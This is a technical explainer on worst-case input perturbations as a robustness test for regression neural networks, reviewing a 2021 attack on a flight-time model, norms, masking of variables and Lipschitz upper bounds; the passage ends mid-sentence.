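# Worst-case perturbation of selected inputs as a test of regression models

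## Worst-case perturbations and what it means to attack a subset

A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's temperature, from a list of known quantities. Engineers usually fit the model to past data and judge it by its average error on data they kept aside. A model with a low average error can still go badly wrong when one of those quantities changes very slightly. In worst-case perturbation analysis, engineers take a prediction, search for the small change in the input data that moves it furthest, and check whether the application can tolerate that movement.

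The method grew out of work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too subtle for the human eye could make such programs choose the wrong category. The terms "attack" and "adversary" come from that field, but the changes need not be deliberate, since a worn sensor or a rounding error also alters data. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, present their search method as an aid for engineers who design safety-critical models. One of their datasets, from the aerospace company Thales, has one row per flight. Its fourteen input variables are columns such as speed, distance, departure delay and airline, and the model uses them to predict a refined estimate of the flight time. A row together with the model's prediction for it is a case.

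### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each input variable. Because inputs can have different units, such as kilometres and minutes, engineers usually express each change in standard deviations of its variable. Suppose flight distance has a standard deviation of 500 km and speed has one of 50 km/h (invented figures). A perturbation that adds 40 km and subtracts 3 km/h then changes distance by 0.08 standard deviations, speed by −0.06 and every other input by zero. The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, which is the rule for turning the list of changes into one number.

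| Norm | Rule | Size of the example |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | add up the changes, ignoring signs | 0.14 |
| l2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.10 |
| l-infinity | take the largest change, ignoring signs | 0.08 |
| count (often written l0) | count the variables that changed | 2 |

The budget is the largest perturbation the search may use, and the norm determines what kind of disturbance it represents. An l-infinity budget lets every variable move by the full amount at once, which suits a set of sensors that each have their own margin of error. Under an l1 budget, the variables share a fixed total, so moving one leaves less for the others. A count limits how many variables change but not how far. That is enough for yes/no data, where a change can have only one size, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it there under the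 name Hamming distance. For continuous variables, a count must be combined with a limit on the size of each change.

### Why regression needs a tolerance

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it turns a correct classification into a wrong one by pushing a case across the boundary between categories. Even a large change fails if it moves the case away from the boundary. Regression has no such boundaries, and almost any change in the data moves the prediction a little. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) write in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that "there is no natural margin in regression tasks."

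Someone therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest output deviation the application can accept. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts a change to an image as an attack on a regression network only if it moves the output by at least a threshold θ, which the user must supply. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) instead fixes the tolerance first, then computes a budget within which the prediction stays inside it. In both cases, the tolerance has to come from knowledge of the application. For example, a five-minute error in a flight time may upset a landing sequence but not matter to a passenger.

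### The general problem

Write $x$ for a case's input variables, $T(x)$ for the model's prediction, $e$ for the perturbation in standard deviations, $\delta$ for the budget and $S$ for the attacked subset, the input variables that the search may change. With $r$ as the reference output, the value from which one measures deviation, the problem is

$$\max_{e}\ \|T(x+e)-r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|\le\delta \ \text{ and } \ e_i=0 \text{ for every variable } i \text{ outside } S.$$

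The solution is the worst-case perturbation. Here $x$ and $e$ are in the same rescaled units. If the model is continuous, as standard neural networks are, and the budget limits the size of the changes, a maximum exists, though several perturbations may reach it.

Before the flight study, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) maximised the distance between the predictions before and after a perturbation of limited size, without restricting which inputs could change. Later that year, Balda and colleagues restricted the perturbation to a subset of the inputs so that they could attack single pixels. A pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, so an attack on one pixel has to change those three together and leave all the others unchanged. They called this a "single subset attack".

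### Variables or cases

"Attacking a subset of inputs" can mean choosing which variables the search can change or choosing which cases to examine, because many people call a whole row of data an input. In a table of flights, the first means choosing columns, such as distance and speed, and holding everything else fixed. The second means choosing rows, such as flights that left late or one flight that went wrong.

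When Gupta and colleagues write in their abstract that they can "optimally attack a subset of inputs", they mean a subset of the variables. In the body of the paper they use the term "input features" and hold the changes to all other variables at zero. Their error measures average over the whole test set, so the experiments restrict which columns are attacked but not which rows. They give two reasons for attacking only some variables. Attacking a few at a time can show which ones the network is sensitive to, and some variables are unsuited to attack. The airline, for example, is one of nineteen unordered categories, so it cannot be changed by a small amount.

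Restricting which variables are perturbed helps an engineer decide which measurement to improve or protect. Comparing cases shows where the model is fragile, which an average can hide. If the worst-case deviation is 2 minutes for one flight and 30 for another, the mean of 16 is far from both. An analyst can also combine the two approaches by computing how far an error in departure delay alone could move the prediction for short flights.

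### Three reference outputs

Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three values that a model's prediction on a changed input can be compared with: the model's original prediction, the true value for the original input, and the correct value for the changed input. They wrote about classifiers but note that the definitions also apply to other measures of error. The choice of comparison matters at least as much in regression.

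For example, a model predicts 103 minutes for a flight that lasted 100. The perturbation lengthens the route enough that the flight would last 110 minutes. The tolerance is 5 minutes. The table compares a model whose prediction rises to 107 with one whose prediction stays at 103.

| Reference output | Value | New prediction 107 | New prediction 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 103 | off by 4, passes | off by 0, passes |
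| True value, original flight | 100 | off by 7, fails | off by 3, passes |
| Correct answer, changed flight | 110 | off by 3, passes | off by 7, fails |

The right row depends on what the perturbation represents. If the aircraft flew the original route and someone recorded the distance wrongly, the model should still predict 100 minutes. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition, because the aim is to find the true answer for the original case when only a corrupted version is available. If the aircraft really flies further, the correct answer is 110, and a model that still predicts 103 is wrong even though its prediction hasn't changed. To assess stability alone, use of the original prediction as the reference is appropriate. The distance between the original and new predictions is the fooling error, which can be computed using only the model.

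The three definitions agree when the model's original prediction was right and a small change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. This is often true of photographs, since altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into a dog. In regression the second condition usually fails, at least slightly, because a longer route does take longer. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a simple family of yes/no rules and found that they sometimes gave significantly different results. They recommend judging the model against the correct answer for the changed input by default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this answer is usually unavailable, so the analyst needs a simulator, a physical law or some other source for it.

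The two references that belong to the original case stay closer together. The deviation from the true value cannot exceed the fooling error plus the model's original error (in the example, 7 = 4 + 3), so the two measures nearly coincide for an accurate model. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove a related result for averages, using squared errors measured from the true regression function, which is the average outcome for cases with the same input variables. Their worst-case risk is between one fifth and two times the quantity obtained by adding the ordinary squared error to the squared worst-case fooling error and subtracting the random noise in the data. A single flight can still pass on one reference and fail on the other. Gupta and colleagues search for the largest deviation from the true value where they have it, so that the attack also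 works on networks of modest accuracy. They also report the fooling error.

### A worked example

Consider a model with three input variables and one output, and measure from the original prediction. At some case the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each variable, is (3, 4, 12). For a small perturbation the prediction then moves by roughly

$$3e_1+4e_2+12e_3.$$

With an l2 budget of 0.1, this sum is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient. Its value is the budget times the gradient's length:

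$$0.1\times\sqrt{3^2+4^2+12^2}=0.1\times 13=1.3.$$

The perturbation is about (0.023, 0.031, 0.092), with most of the budget going to the steep third variable. Holding that variable fixed leaves the whole budget for the other two, so the perturbation becomes (0.06, 0.08, 0) and the deviation is 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5.

The restriction has to be part of the search. Solving the full problem and then setting the third change to zero would leave (0.023, 0.031, 0), which moves the prediction by only 0.19. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses a mask to build in the restriction.

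Other norms give other figures for the same slopes, as closed-form solutions by Balda and colleagues make easy to compute.

| Budget of 0.1 in | All three variables free | First two free | Third alone free |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| l2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| l-infinity | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Under l1, the worst-case perturbation puts the whole budget on the free variable with the steepest slope. Under l-infinity, every free variable moves by the full 0.1, so the effects of separate groups add up (0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9). Under l2, the squares of the effects add up. An engineer who measures two groups separately therefore cannot, in general, add the results to get the joint effect.

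When a model has several outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian. Balda and colleagues note that even this simplified problem is then NP-hard for an l-infinity budget with the output deviation measured in l2, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. They use a fast step-by-step rule that isn't guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

### The nesting rule and the limits of a search

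In every row of that table, freeing all three variables gives at least as large a deviation as freeing only some of them. This holds for any model. If subset B contains every variable in subset A, then any perturbation allowed in the search over A is also allowed in the search over B, so the maximum over B is at least as large. By this nesting rule, allowing more variables to change at the same budget can never lower the true maximum deviation. The rule holds for any norm or reference output, and whether or not the model is smooth, provided that the norm, reference output, model, scaling and case stay the same. Similarly, examining more cases can never lower the largest deviation found, though it can easily lower the average.

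The rule concerns the true maximum, but a search may not find it and so gives only a lower bound. In the worked example, 1.3 is only an estimate from the slopes at one point, so the engineer still has to run the model on the perturbed case. If the prediction then moves by 1.1, the true worst case is at least 1.1 and may be much larger. A prediction can be flat at the case itself and climb steeply a short distance away, and a search that relies on the local slopes will miss the climb. More elaborate searches take many steps or start from many points, but a neural network's output can have many separate peaks within the budget, and the search may not reach the highest one.

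In one published case, the search missed the worst perturbations. In 2021 Gupta and colleagues attacked a small network that predicts wine quality scores from eleven measurements. With a budget of 0.1, the average fooling error was 0.12 when all eleven variables were free and 0.13 when only eight were. At double the budget, the errors were 0.21 with eleven free and 0.22 with eight. The eleven-variable search could also have used the perturbations that produced the 0.13, so its true maximum was at least 0.13. It may have missed that maximum partly because the method picks its final perturbation by deviation from the true value rather than by fooling error. This is a reason not to read much into small differences between subsets.

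A search can therefore prove that a model fails, by finding a perturbation that breaks the tolerance, but not that it passes. Proving that it passes requires an upper bound on the effect of any perturbation within the budget. Zhang and Frank compute such bounds for a version of the model that averages its predictions over random noise. They estimate the necessary statistics from samples, so their guarantee holds only with high probability.

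### Average-case sensitivity

Engineers have long used Sobol indices to measure which variables matter. These indices treat the input variables as random and divide the variance of the output among them. As *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) defines them, a first-order index gives the contribution of one variable alone, and a total-order index adds all its interactions with others. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) covers their use on neural networks. The indices describe typical behaviour over the whole range of the data. They depend on the probability distribution that the analyst assumes for each variable, a weakness that Hart and Gremaud (2018) examine in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. A worst-case search needs no such distribution, but its result holds only for the cases and the budget examined.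 The two methods can rank variables in opposite order. Suppose one variable moves flight times by a standard deviation of 3 minutes across all flights, while another, independent of it, adds 10 minutes to one flight in a thousand and has no effect on the rest. The second accounts for about 1% of the variance, but it can matter most for a flight close to the threshold at which the 10 minutes are added.

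## Flight times: attacking selected input variables

Gupta and colleagues presented their attack in August 2021 at a workshop on AI safety. They came from the French engineering school CentraleSupélec and from Thales. One of the fourteen input variables in their flight model is an earlier estimate of the same flight time.

The attack is a white-box method, so it requires the trained network's structure and weights, which engineers have when they test their own model. It also has to be fast, because a test covers many cases (739,891 flights here), and the exact worst-case perturbation of a neural network is difficult to find even for one. Gupta and colleagues therefore use a rule that instead produces a strong perturbation from one calculation of slopes and a few runs of the network.

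### From slopes to a direction

The first step replaces the network, close to the case, with a linear approximation:

$$T(x+e)\approx T(x)+J(x)\,e.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, which ordinary neural-network software can compute by backpropagation, the procedure used in training. For this step only, Gupta and colleagues treat the model's prediction as the true value. They then find the perturbation within the budget that makes $J(x)e$ as large as possible.

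The budget takes the form $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}e\|_p\le\delta$, with $e$ now in the variables' original units. The weighting matrix $\Sigma$ is typically the covariance matrix of the input variables, a table of how much each one varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with zeros for every pair, the budget simply measures each change in standard deviations. Writing $e=\delta\,\Sigma^{1/2}e'$ turns the problem into

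$$\max_{e'}\ \|J(x)\,\Sigma^{1/2}e'\|_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|e'\|_p\le 1,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the norms for the input and output changes. The published version has "minimize" at this point, and the same slip occurs in a later step. A minimum would be useless, since leaving the data alone achieves it, and the solutions that follow in the paper all maximise.

A more familiar kind of attack follows the slope of the error instead of the Jacobian. Balda and colleagues explained in 2018 why this fails when the reference output is the model's own prediction. The error is then zero at the starting point, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is also zero and gives no direction. This problem doesn't arise with the Jacobian, and they avoided it by starting from a small random perturbation.

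For six combinations of norms, the maximum has an exact solution. Take a model with two outputs and three input variables, already rescaled, whose Jacobian at some case is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column belongs to an input variable and each row to an output. Raising variable 3 by one unit raises the first output by 3 and has no effect on the second.

| Norm of the budget | Norm of the output change | Where to find the solution | Perturbation for a budget of 1 | Output change |
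|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | l2 | the direction that the Jacobian stretches most (its leading singular vector) | (0.32, 0, 0.95) | 3.16 |
| l2 | l-infinity | along the row with the greatest l2 length | (0.32, 0, 0.95) | 3.16 |
| l-infinity | l-infinity | the signs of the row whose slopes have the largest total size | (1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| l1 | l1 | the column whose slopes have the largest total size | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
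| l1 | l2 | the column with the greatest l2 length | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| l1 | l-infinity | the column with the single steepest slope | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |

The flight model has one output, so its Jacobian is a single row and the choice of output norm makes no difference. The six solutions therefore reduce to the three in the earlier worked example, one for each norm of the perturbation budget.

When the weighting is diagonal, the l1 attack changes a single variable. An engineer can run it over a test set to find the most sensitive variable for each case and count how often each variable comes up. With a full covariance matrix, the final multiplication by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ spreads a change in one entry of $e'$ over several variables.

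### Choosing the sign

A straight line rises in one direction as much as it falls in the other, so $e$ and $-e$ are equally good at this stage. In the second step, the engineer runs the network on both and keeps the one whose prediction lies further from the true value. If the true value is unknown, the engineer uses the original prediction instead. This step is exact because the deviations come from the network itself.

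When the model has one output, the second step also makes up for having treated the prediction as the true value. Suppose a model predicts 103 minutes for a flight that lasted 100, and the attack can move the prediction by 4 minutes either way. Moving it down to 99 gives an error of 1 minute and moving it up to 107 gives an error of 7, so the engineer keeps the upward version. Under the linear approximation, no other direction would have produced a larger error.

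This can fail when a model has several outputs. In the example above, suppose the second output is already wrong by 5. The l2 attack moves the first output by 3.16, for a total deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+3.16^2}=5.9$. Moving variable 2 by one unit would have raised the second output's error from 5 to 7. The second step doesn't try this because it compares only the two signs of the direction it received. The problem doesn't arise in the study because all four models have a single output.

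Gupta and colleagues describe an optional refinement for l2 deviations. Starting from the perturbation already found, the search repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the deviation, and moves back inside the budget whenever it leaves. They report only a marginal improvement. The quick rule therefore seems to land near a local peak, though a search that starts there could easily miss a higher peak elsewhere.

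Repetition helped more in the 2018 experiments of Balda and colleagues. On a network that adds colour to grey photographs, recalculating the slopes along the way lowered output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error rose more than tenfold. They averaged over only 20 images, and networks that produce whole images may be less linear within the allowed perturbation than small networks for tabular data.

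### Holding variables fixed

To attack only some of the variables, Gupta and colleagues introduce a diagonal masking matrix $D$, with a 1 for each attacked variable and a 0 for each of the others. They replace $\Sigma^{1/2}$ with $D\Sigma^{1/2}D$ and solve the problem as before. When the weighting is diagonal, this is equivalent to setting the Jacobian's columns for the fixed variables to zero before the search begins.

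Suppose that only variables 1 and 2 may change in the example. The masked Jacobian is

$$JD=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the best perturbation puts the whole budget on variable 2, for an output change of 2. The shortcut of cancelling variable 3 in the full l2 attack, (0.32, 0, 0.95), leaves (0.32, 0, 0), which moves the output by only 0.32. Scaling it up to use the whole budget gives (1, 0, 0), which moves the output by 1, still half of what is possible. The full attack put nothing on variable 2 because it was aimed entirely at the first output, so no amount of rescaling can recover the right direction.

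The shortcut computes the attack on all variables and then zeroes the changes to the fixed ones. How much this weakens the attack depends on the model and the norm. With one output and an l2 budget, the remaining perturbation has the right direction and only needs rescaling to use the full budget. Under l-infinity, no rescaling is needed, since every variable already moves by its full allowance. Under l1, no perturbation remains if the full attack changed only one variable and that variable is held fixed.

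In their earlier single subset attack, Balda and colleagues divide the variables into groups of equal size, look for the worst perturbation of each group under an l-infinity budget, and keep the group that changes the output most. Every variable in a group moves by the full budget, so only the signs need choosing. To choose them quickly, they start with the variable that has the strongest effect, then take the others in order of strength and give each the sign that reinforces the total so far. Gupta and colleagues instead leave the choice of group to the engineer.

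Balda and colleagues tested their method on images. A network that compresses small colour pictures and then restores them withstood changes to one pixel. Changes to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, degraded its output considerably more than random changes did. They also noted that the Jacobian of a network that restores colour images of 680 by 480 pixels has about $8\times10^{11}$ entries. The flight model's Jacobian is one short row, which is why the approach suits tables so well. The 2021 study applied the method to tabular data, with a choice of norms and a weighting for variables in different units.

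### Correlated variables

The masking formula has a flaw that appears when the weighting matrix includes correlations. Take two variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and attack only the first:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original l2 budget requires $e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e\le\delta^2$. For a perturbation $(t,0)$ this becomes $t^2/(1-0.8^2)\le\delta^2$, so the first variable may move by at most $0.6\,\delta$. The masked formula moves it by $\delta$ times the top-left entry of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which is $(\sqrt{1.8}+\sqrt{0.2})/2=0.894$. The perturbation is therefore about one and a half times as large as the budget allows.

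The figure of 0.6 has a clear meaning. It is the standard deviation that remains in the first variable once the second is known, assuming a linear relationship. Two variables that normally rise and fall together make a change in one alone unusual, and the budget treats unusual changes as large. An engineer could also decide to ignore the second variable and measure the first by its own standard deviation, which would allow a move of $\delta$. The masked formula gives neither answer. The version that keeps to the original l2 budget replaces the masked matrix, for the attacked subset $S$, with

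$$\left[(\Sigma^{-1})_{SS}\right]^{-1/2},$$

which means inverting $\Sigma$ first, keeping the rows and columns of the attacked variables, and only then inverting back and taking the square root. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, all of these calculations agree.

The error can even make the nesting rule appear to fail. Suppose the output has slopes of 1 and −0.8 in the two variables. When both variables are free, the best attack within the budget moves the output by $0.6\,\delta$. The masked attack on the first variable alone moves it by $0.894\,\delta$, but only because it exceeds the budget.

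Some input variables in the flight data are correlated, so a weighting that accounts for correlations would be a natural choice. The distance of a flight depends largely on the coordinates of its two airports, which are also inputs, and the initial estimate of flight time presumably depends on distance and speed. Gupta and colleagues do not state which $\Sigma$ they used in their experiments, but they scaled every variable to the same variance, which fits a diagonal weighting. If the weighting was diagonal, the masking is correct.

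### Four datasets

The study covers the flight data and three public datasets.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Cases | Input variables | Variables in the subset attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | hourly electrical energy output | 9,568 | 4 | 3 |
| Red wine | quality score from 0 to 10 | 1,599 | 11 | 8 |
| Abalone | age of a shellfish, from its body measurements | 4,177 | 8 | 7 |
| Flights | flight time | 3,698,627 | 14 | 10 |

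For the three public datasets, each network trained on four fifths of the cases, and the attacks used the rest. The networks range from two hidden layers of ten and six units for the power plant to four layers of 256 units for abalone. All use ReLU, a standard component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built this way is exactly linear within small regions and changes slope at their borders, so the linear approximation holds until the perturbation crosses a border.

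Gupta and colleagues report three measures. One is the mean error, measured from the true values, and another is the mean fooling error. The third is a relative measure. For a case whose error was $b$ before the attack and $a$ after it, they calculate

$$\frac{2(a-b)}{a+b}$$

and average the result over the cases where it is positive. A value of 0.67 corresponds to a doubled error and a value of 1 to a tripled one.

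For comparison, they also perturbed the data with three kinds of random noise, scaled to the same budget. The results below are for l2 budgets with all variables free. The table shows a range where the three kinds of noise gave different results.

| Dataset | Budget | Mean error, unperturbed | Mean error, random noise | Mean error, attack | Fooling error, random noise | Fooling error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
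| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013–0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0068–0.0069 | 0.0142 | 0.0025–0.0027 | 0.0080 |
| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.58 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.12 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.36 |
| Abalone | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026–0.0027 | 0.0118 |
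| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.0107 | 0.0325 | 0.0051–0.0054 | 0.0240 |

With a budget of 0.1, the attack more than doubled the mean error for flight times, while random noise of the same size raised it by about 4%. The paper gives no unit for these errors, so an engineer cannot convert an error of 0.0209 into minutes and compare it with a tolerance.

In every row, the mean error under attack is close to its upper limit, the sum of the unperturbed error and the fooling error. For flights at the smaller budget, this limit is 0.0092 + 0.0118 = 0.0210, and the measured error is 0.0209. The two are close because the second step of the method pushes nearly every prediction away from the truth. Random noise pushes some predictions towards the truth and others away from it, so most of its effect on the mean error cancels out.

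Gupta and colleagues plotted the change in error for each test case and found that random noise sometimes reduced the error, whereas their attack did not. This difference arises largely because the attack chooses its sign. If random perturbations could also be chosen from $e$ and $-e$, they would almost always raise the error too, and the mean error for flights would be about 0.012. The attack's mean error of 0.0209 would still be much higher, since much of a random perturbation lies in directions that hardly affect the output. The relative measure has the opposite bias, making random noise look more harmful than it is, because it leaves out the cases in which noise reduced the error.

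### What the norms reveal about the flight model

Gupta and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with l1 and l-infinity budgets. The figures below are for a budget of 0.1 when all variables can be perturbed.

| Norm of the budget | Mean error under attack | Fooling error, attack | Fooling error, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.0185 | 0.0095 | 0.0007–0.0008 |
| l2 | 0.0209 | 0.0118 | 0.0026–0.0027 |
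| l-infinity | 0.0311 | 0.0220 | 0.0047–0.0099 |

They present these results as evidence that the attack works under any of the three norms. If the weighting was diagonal, the results also show that the prediction for a typical flight depends mostly on one or a few variables. The l1 attack, which changes one variable per flight, achieved 0.0095, or 81% of the effect of the l2 attack. If the ten continuous variables had equal slopes and the others had none, changing one variable could achieve only 32% ($1/\sqrt{10}$). The l-infinity attack changes every variable by the full budget, but its effect was only 2.3 times that of the l1 attack, compared with ten times if the ten slopes were equal.

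Gupta and colleagues do not report which variable the l1 attack selected, or whether it was the same one for most flights. Engineers could have used a count of how often each variable was selected to decide which measurement to check first.

### Attacks on part of the variables

The subset experiments used l2 budgets and attacked one subset of the variables per dataset. In the abalone and flight data, the subset left out the categorical variables, such as the airline. The other two datasets have only continuous variables, and their subsets left out one of four and three of eleven, but the omitted variables are not named.

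| Dataset | Budget | Fooling error, all variables | Fooling error, subset | Relative measure, all variables | Relative measure, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Power plant | 0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0070 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Red wine | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Red wine | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
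| Abalone | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Flights | 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Flights | 0.2 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

A model can be sensitive to a variable even if fixing it lowers the fooling error only slightly, because effects add up as squares under an l2 budget. On the power plant data, fixing one variable lowered the error by 15%. If all four variables can move the output by 0.0040 and the other three by 0.0034, the fixed variable alone can move it by about $\sqrt{0.0040^2-0.0034^2}=0.0021$, more than half of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation applies to single cases and the figures are averages.

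The same arithmetic weakens the main conclusion that Gupta and colleagues draw from these results, that categorical variables "have little effect". If a flight's continuous variables can move the prediction by 0.0120 and its categorical ones by 0.0010, together they can move it by 0.01204, which still appears in the table as 0.0120. A more basic problem is that a small perturbation of a categorical variable may not produce a possible flight. Engineers often encode the airline as a set of yes/no columns, one for each category, and Gupta and colleagues describe this encoding for the public datasets. A small perturbation then makes a flight belong slightly less to one airline and slightly more to another. To find out whether the airline matters, an engineer would switch the flight to another airline and run the model again.

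The published figures for the attack on all flight variables also differ slightly between tables. At the same budget, one table gives a relative measure of 0.91 and a fooling error of 0.0120, while another gives 0.96 and 0.0118. The relative measure is 0.96 when fewer variables are free, so it seems to rise only when compared with the 0.91 figure.

### Why fewer variables did more damage to the wine model

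In the wine results, the fooling error is higher with three variables fixed than with all eleven free. If both searches used the same model and budget, the nesting rule implies that the wider search missed stronger perturbations.

Rounding can't fully explain why the figure for the subset is larger. Consistent rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the subset's figure must have been larger before rounding too. Rounding may have exaggerated the gap, since the unrounded figures could be as close as 0.1249 and 0.1251.

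The linear approximation is a more likely cause. If a model is linear within the budget, doubling the budget doubles the fooling error. The error did double for the power plant (0.0040 to 0.0080) and abalone (0.36 to 0.72), and very nearly doubled for flights. For wine it grew by a factor of only 1.75, and by less than 1.9 even after allowing for rounding. Of the four models, the wine model has the slopes that change most within the budget. The search with all variables free may therefore use part of its budget on variables whose slopes are steep at the case but flatten a short distance away, while the restricted search uses all of it on variables whose slopes stay steep.

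The choice of sign can add to this. Suppose a wine has a true score of 5.0 and the model predicts 5.3. One sign raises the prediction by 0.10 and the other lowers it by 0.16. The method keeps the first, because 5.40 is further from 5.0 than 5.14 is, and records a fooling error of 0.10, although the other sign would have given 0.16. On a linear model both signs would move the prediction equally far, so this can happen only where the linear approximation fails. The relative measure also rose for wine, from 0.41 to 0.44 and from 0.56 to 0.60. The choice of sign is unlikely to explain that rise, because the relative measure depends on the distance from the true value, which the choice of sign increases.

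A covariance matrix with correlations could also have produced the reversal, through the overspending described above. The paper doesn't rule this out, but its published results show the curvature of the wine model, which would be enough on its own to cause the reversal.

After running both searches, an engineer can add the perturbation found by the restricted search to the candidates of the unrestricted search and keep the candidate with the largest fooling error. This step takes little extra computation and guarantees that the results obey the nesting rule.

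### Later work and missing cases

The 2021 attack has no public code, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field. Outsiders would therefore have to rebuild the experiment to settle the question. The review covers literature up to March 2025 and lists 61 attacks on models for tabular data, 58 of which target classification. Its gradient-based methods include the 2021 attack and two others that can handle regression. One, by Kong and Ge (2023), maximises the output change in repeated small steps. The other, from 2020, also handles classification. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that regression still lacks both theory and agreed ways to evaluate attacks.

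Masking has meanwhile become the usual way to protect variables that an attacker couldn't change, such as a date of birth. The review also describes a requirement that the variables in a row remain consistent with one another, which a mask alone does not ensure. Some newer attacks on classifiers change a variable and also update those that depend on it. For flights, such an attack would adjust the distance if it moved an airport. The 2021 attack can lengthen the route without moving either airport, which is a reasonable model of a recording error but not of a flight that could take place.

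Gupta and colleagues report averages over the test set and histograms of the change in error, but they don't identify any individual flight as fragile. The vertical axis of the histogram for the attack on flights runs to 80,000 flights, so a bar for fifty badly affected flights would be too short to see. They had to calculate a deviation for each of the 739,891 flights to obtain the averages. Sorting those deviations would have shown which flights the model handles worst and whether those flights had anything in common, such as a long route or a late departure.

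## The same flight-time model: upper bounds for groups of variables

Sorting the flights by deviation would still rank them only by what one search found. To approve a model, an engineer needs an upper bound on the deviation that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Gupta and colleagues worked on this problem in 2022, using the same flight data and a network with ten hidden layers of 30 units each. They wrote that industrial safety experts generally prefer a proof of stability to tests on a finished model, because testing effort is limited.

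### A limit on the slope everywhere

The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on output change per unit of input change. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the model $T$ if

$$\|T(x+e)-T(x)\|\le L\,\|e\|$$

for every case $x$ and every perturbation $e$. For a network with one output and an l2 budget, the smallest $L$ that works is the length of the gradient where the prediction is steepest. Unlike the gradient at one flight, which the 2021 attack used, it also covers any steeper climb nearby and flights that nobody has recorded yet. If the gradient's length of 13 in the earlier worked example were also a Lipschitz constant, the estimated deviation of 1.3 would be a guaranteed maximum.

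A single constant doesn't tell an engineer which measurement to improve. Gupta and colleagues therefore defined a partial Lipschitz constant for any chosen group $S$ of input variables, by changing how they measure the size of a perturbation:

$$\|e\|_{S,\varepsilon}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}e_i^2+\sum_{i\notin S}\left(\frac{e_i}{\varepsilon}\right)^2},\qquad 0<\varepsilon\le 1.$$

ε sets how much of the budget is used by moving a variable outside the group. At ε = 0.1, moving such a variable by 0.1 standard deviations uses as much of the budget as moving a variable in the group by a full standard deviation. At ε = 1, equal moves in any variable, measured in standard deviations, use the same amount, which gives the ordinary constant for the whole model. As ε approaches zero, the budget allows almost no movement in the outside variables, so only the group counts. This limit corresponds to the mask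 in the 2021 attack. Statistically, ε can also be read as the typical size of errors in the outside variables relative to those in the group.

For a linear model with slopes (3, 4, 12), the partial constant of the first two variables is

$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2+(12\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The upper bound falls from 13 at ε = 1 to 7.8 at ε = 0.5 and 5.1 at ε = 0.1, and it approaches 5 as ε goes to 0. At ε = 0.5, the third variable still contributes 36 to the sum of squares, while the other two together contribute 25, so isolating a group requires a much smaller ε.

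Partial constants obey the nesting rule. They bound the constant for the whole model but don't add up to it. If two groups have no variable in common and every other variable is fixed, their joint constant under l2 is at least the larger of their two partial constants and at most the square root of the sum of the squares of those constants.

### How LipSDP finds a bound

Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard in general. The simplest upper bound comes from finding the most that each layer can stretch a change, known as its spectral norm, and multiplying these factors together. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give a small example in which this bound is too high. Their network has two ReLU units and computes

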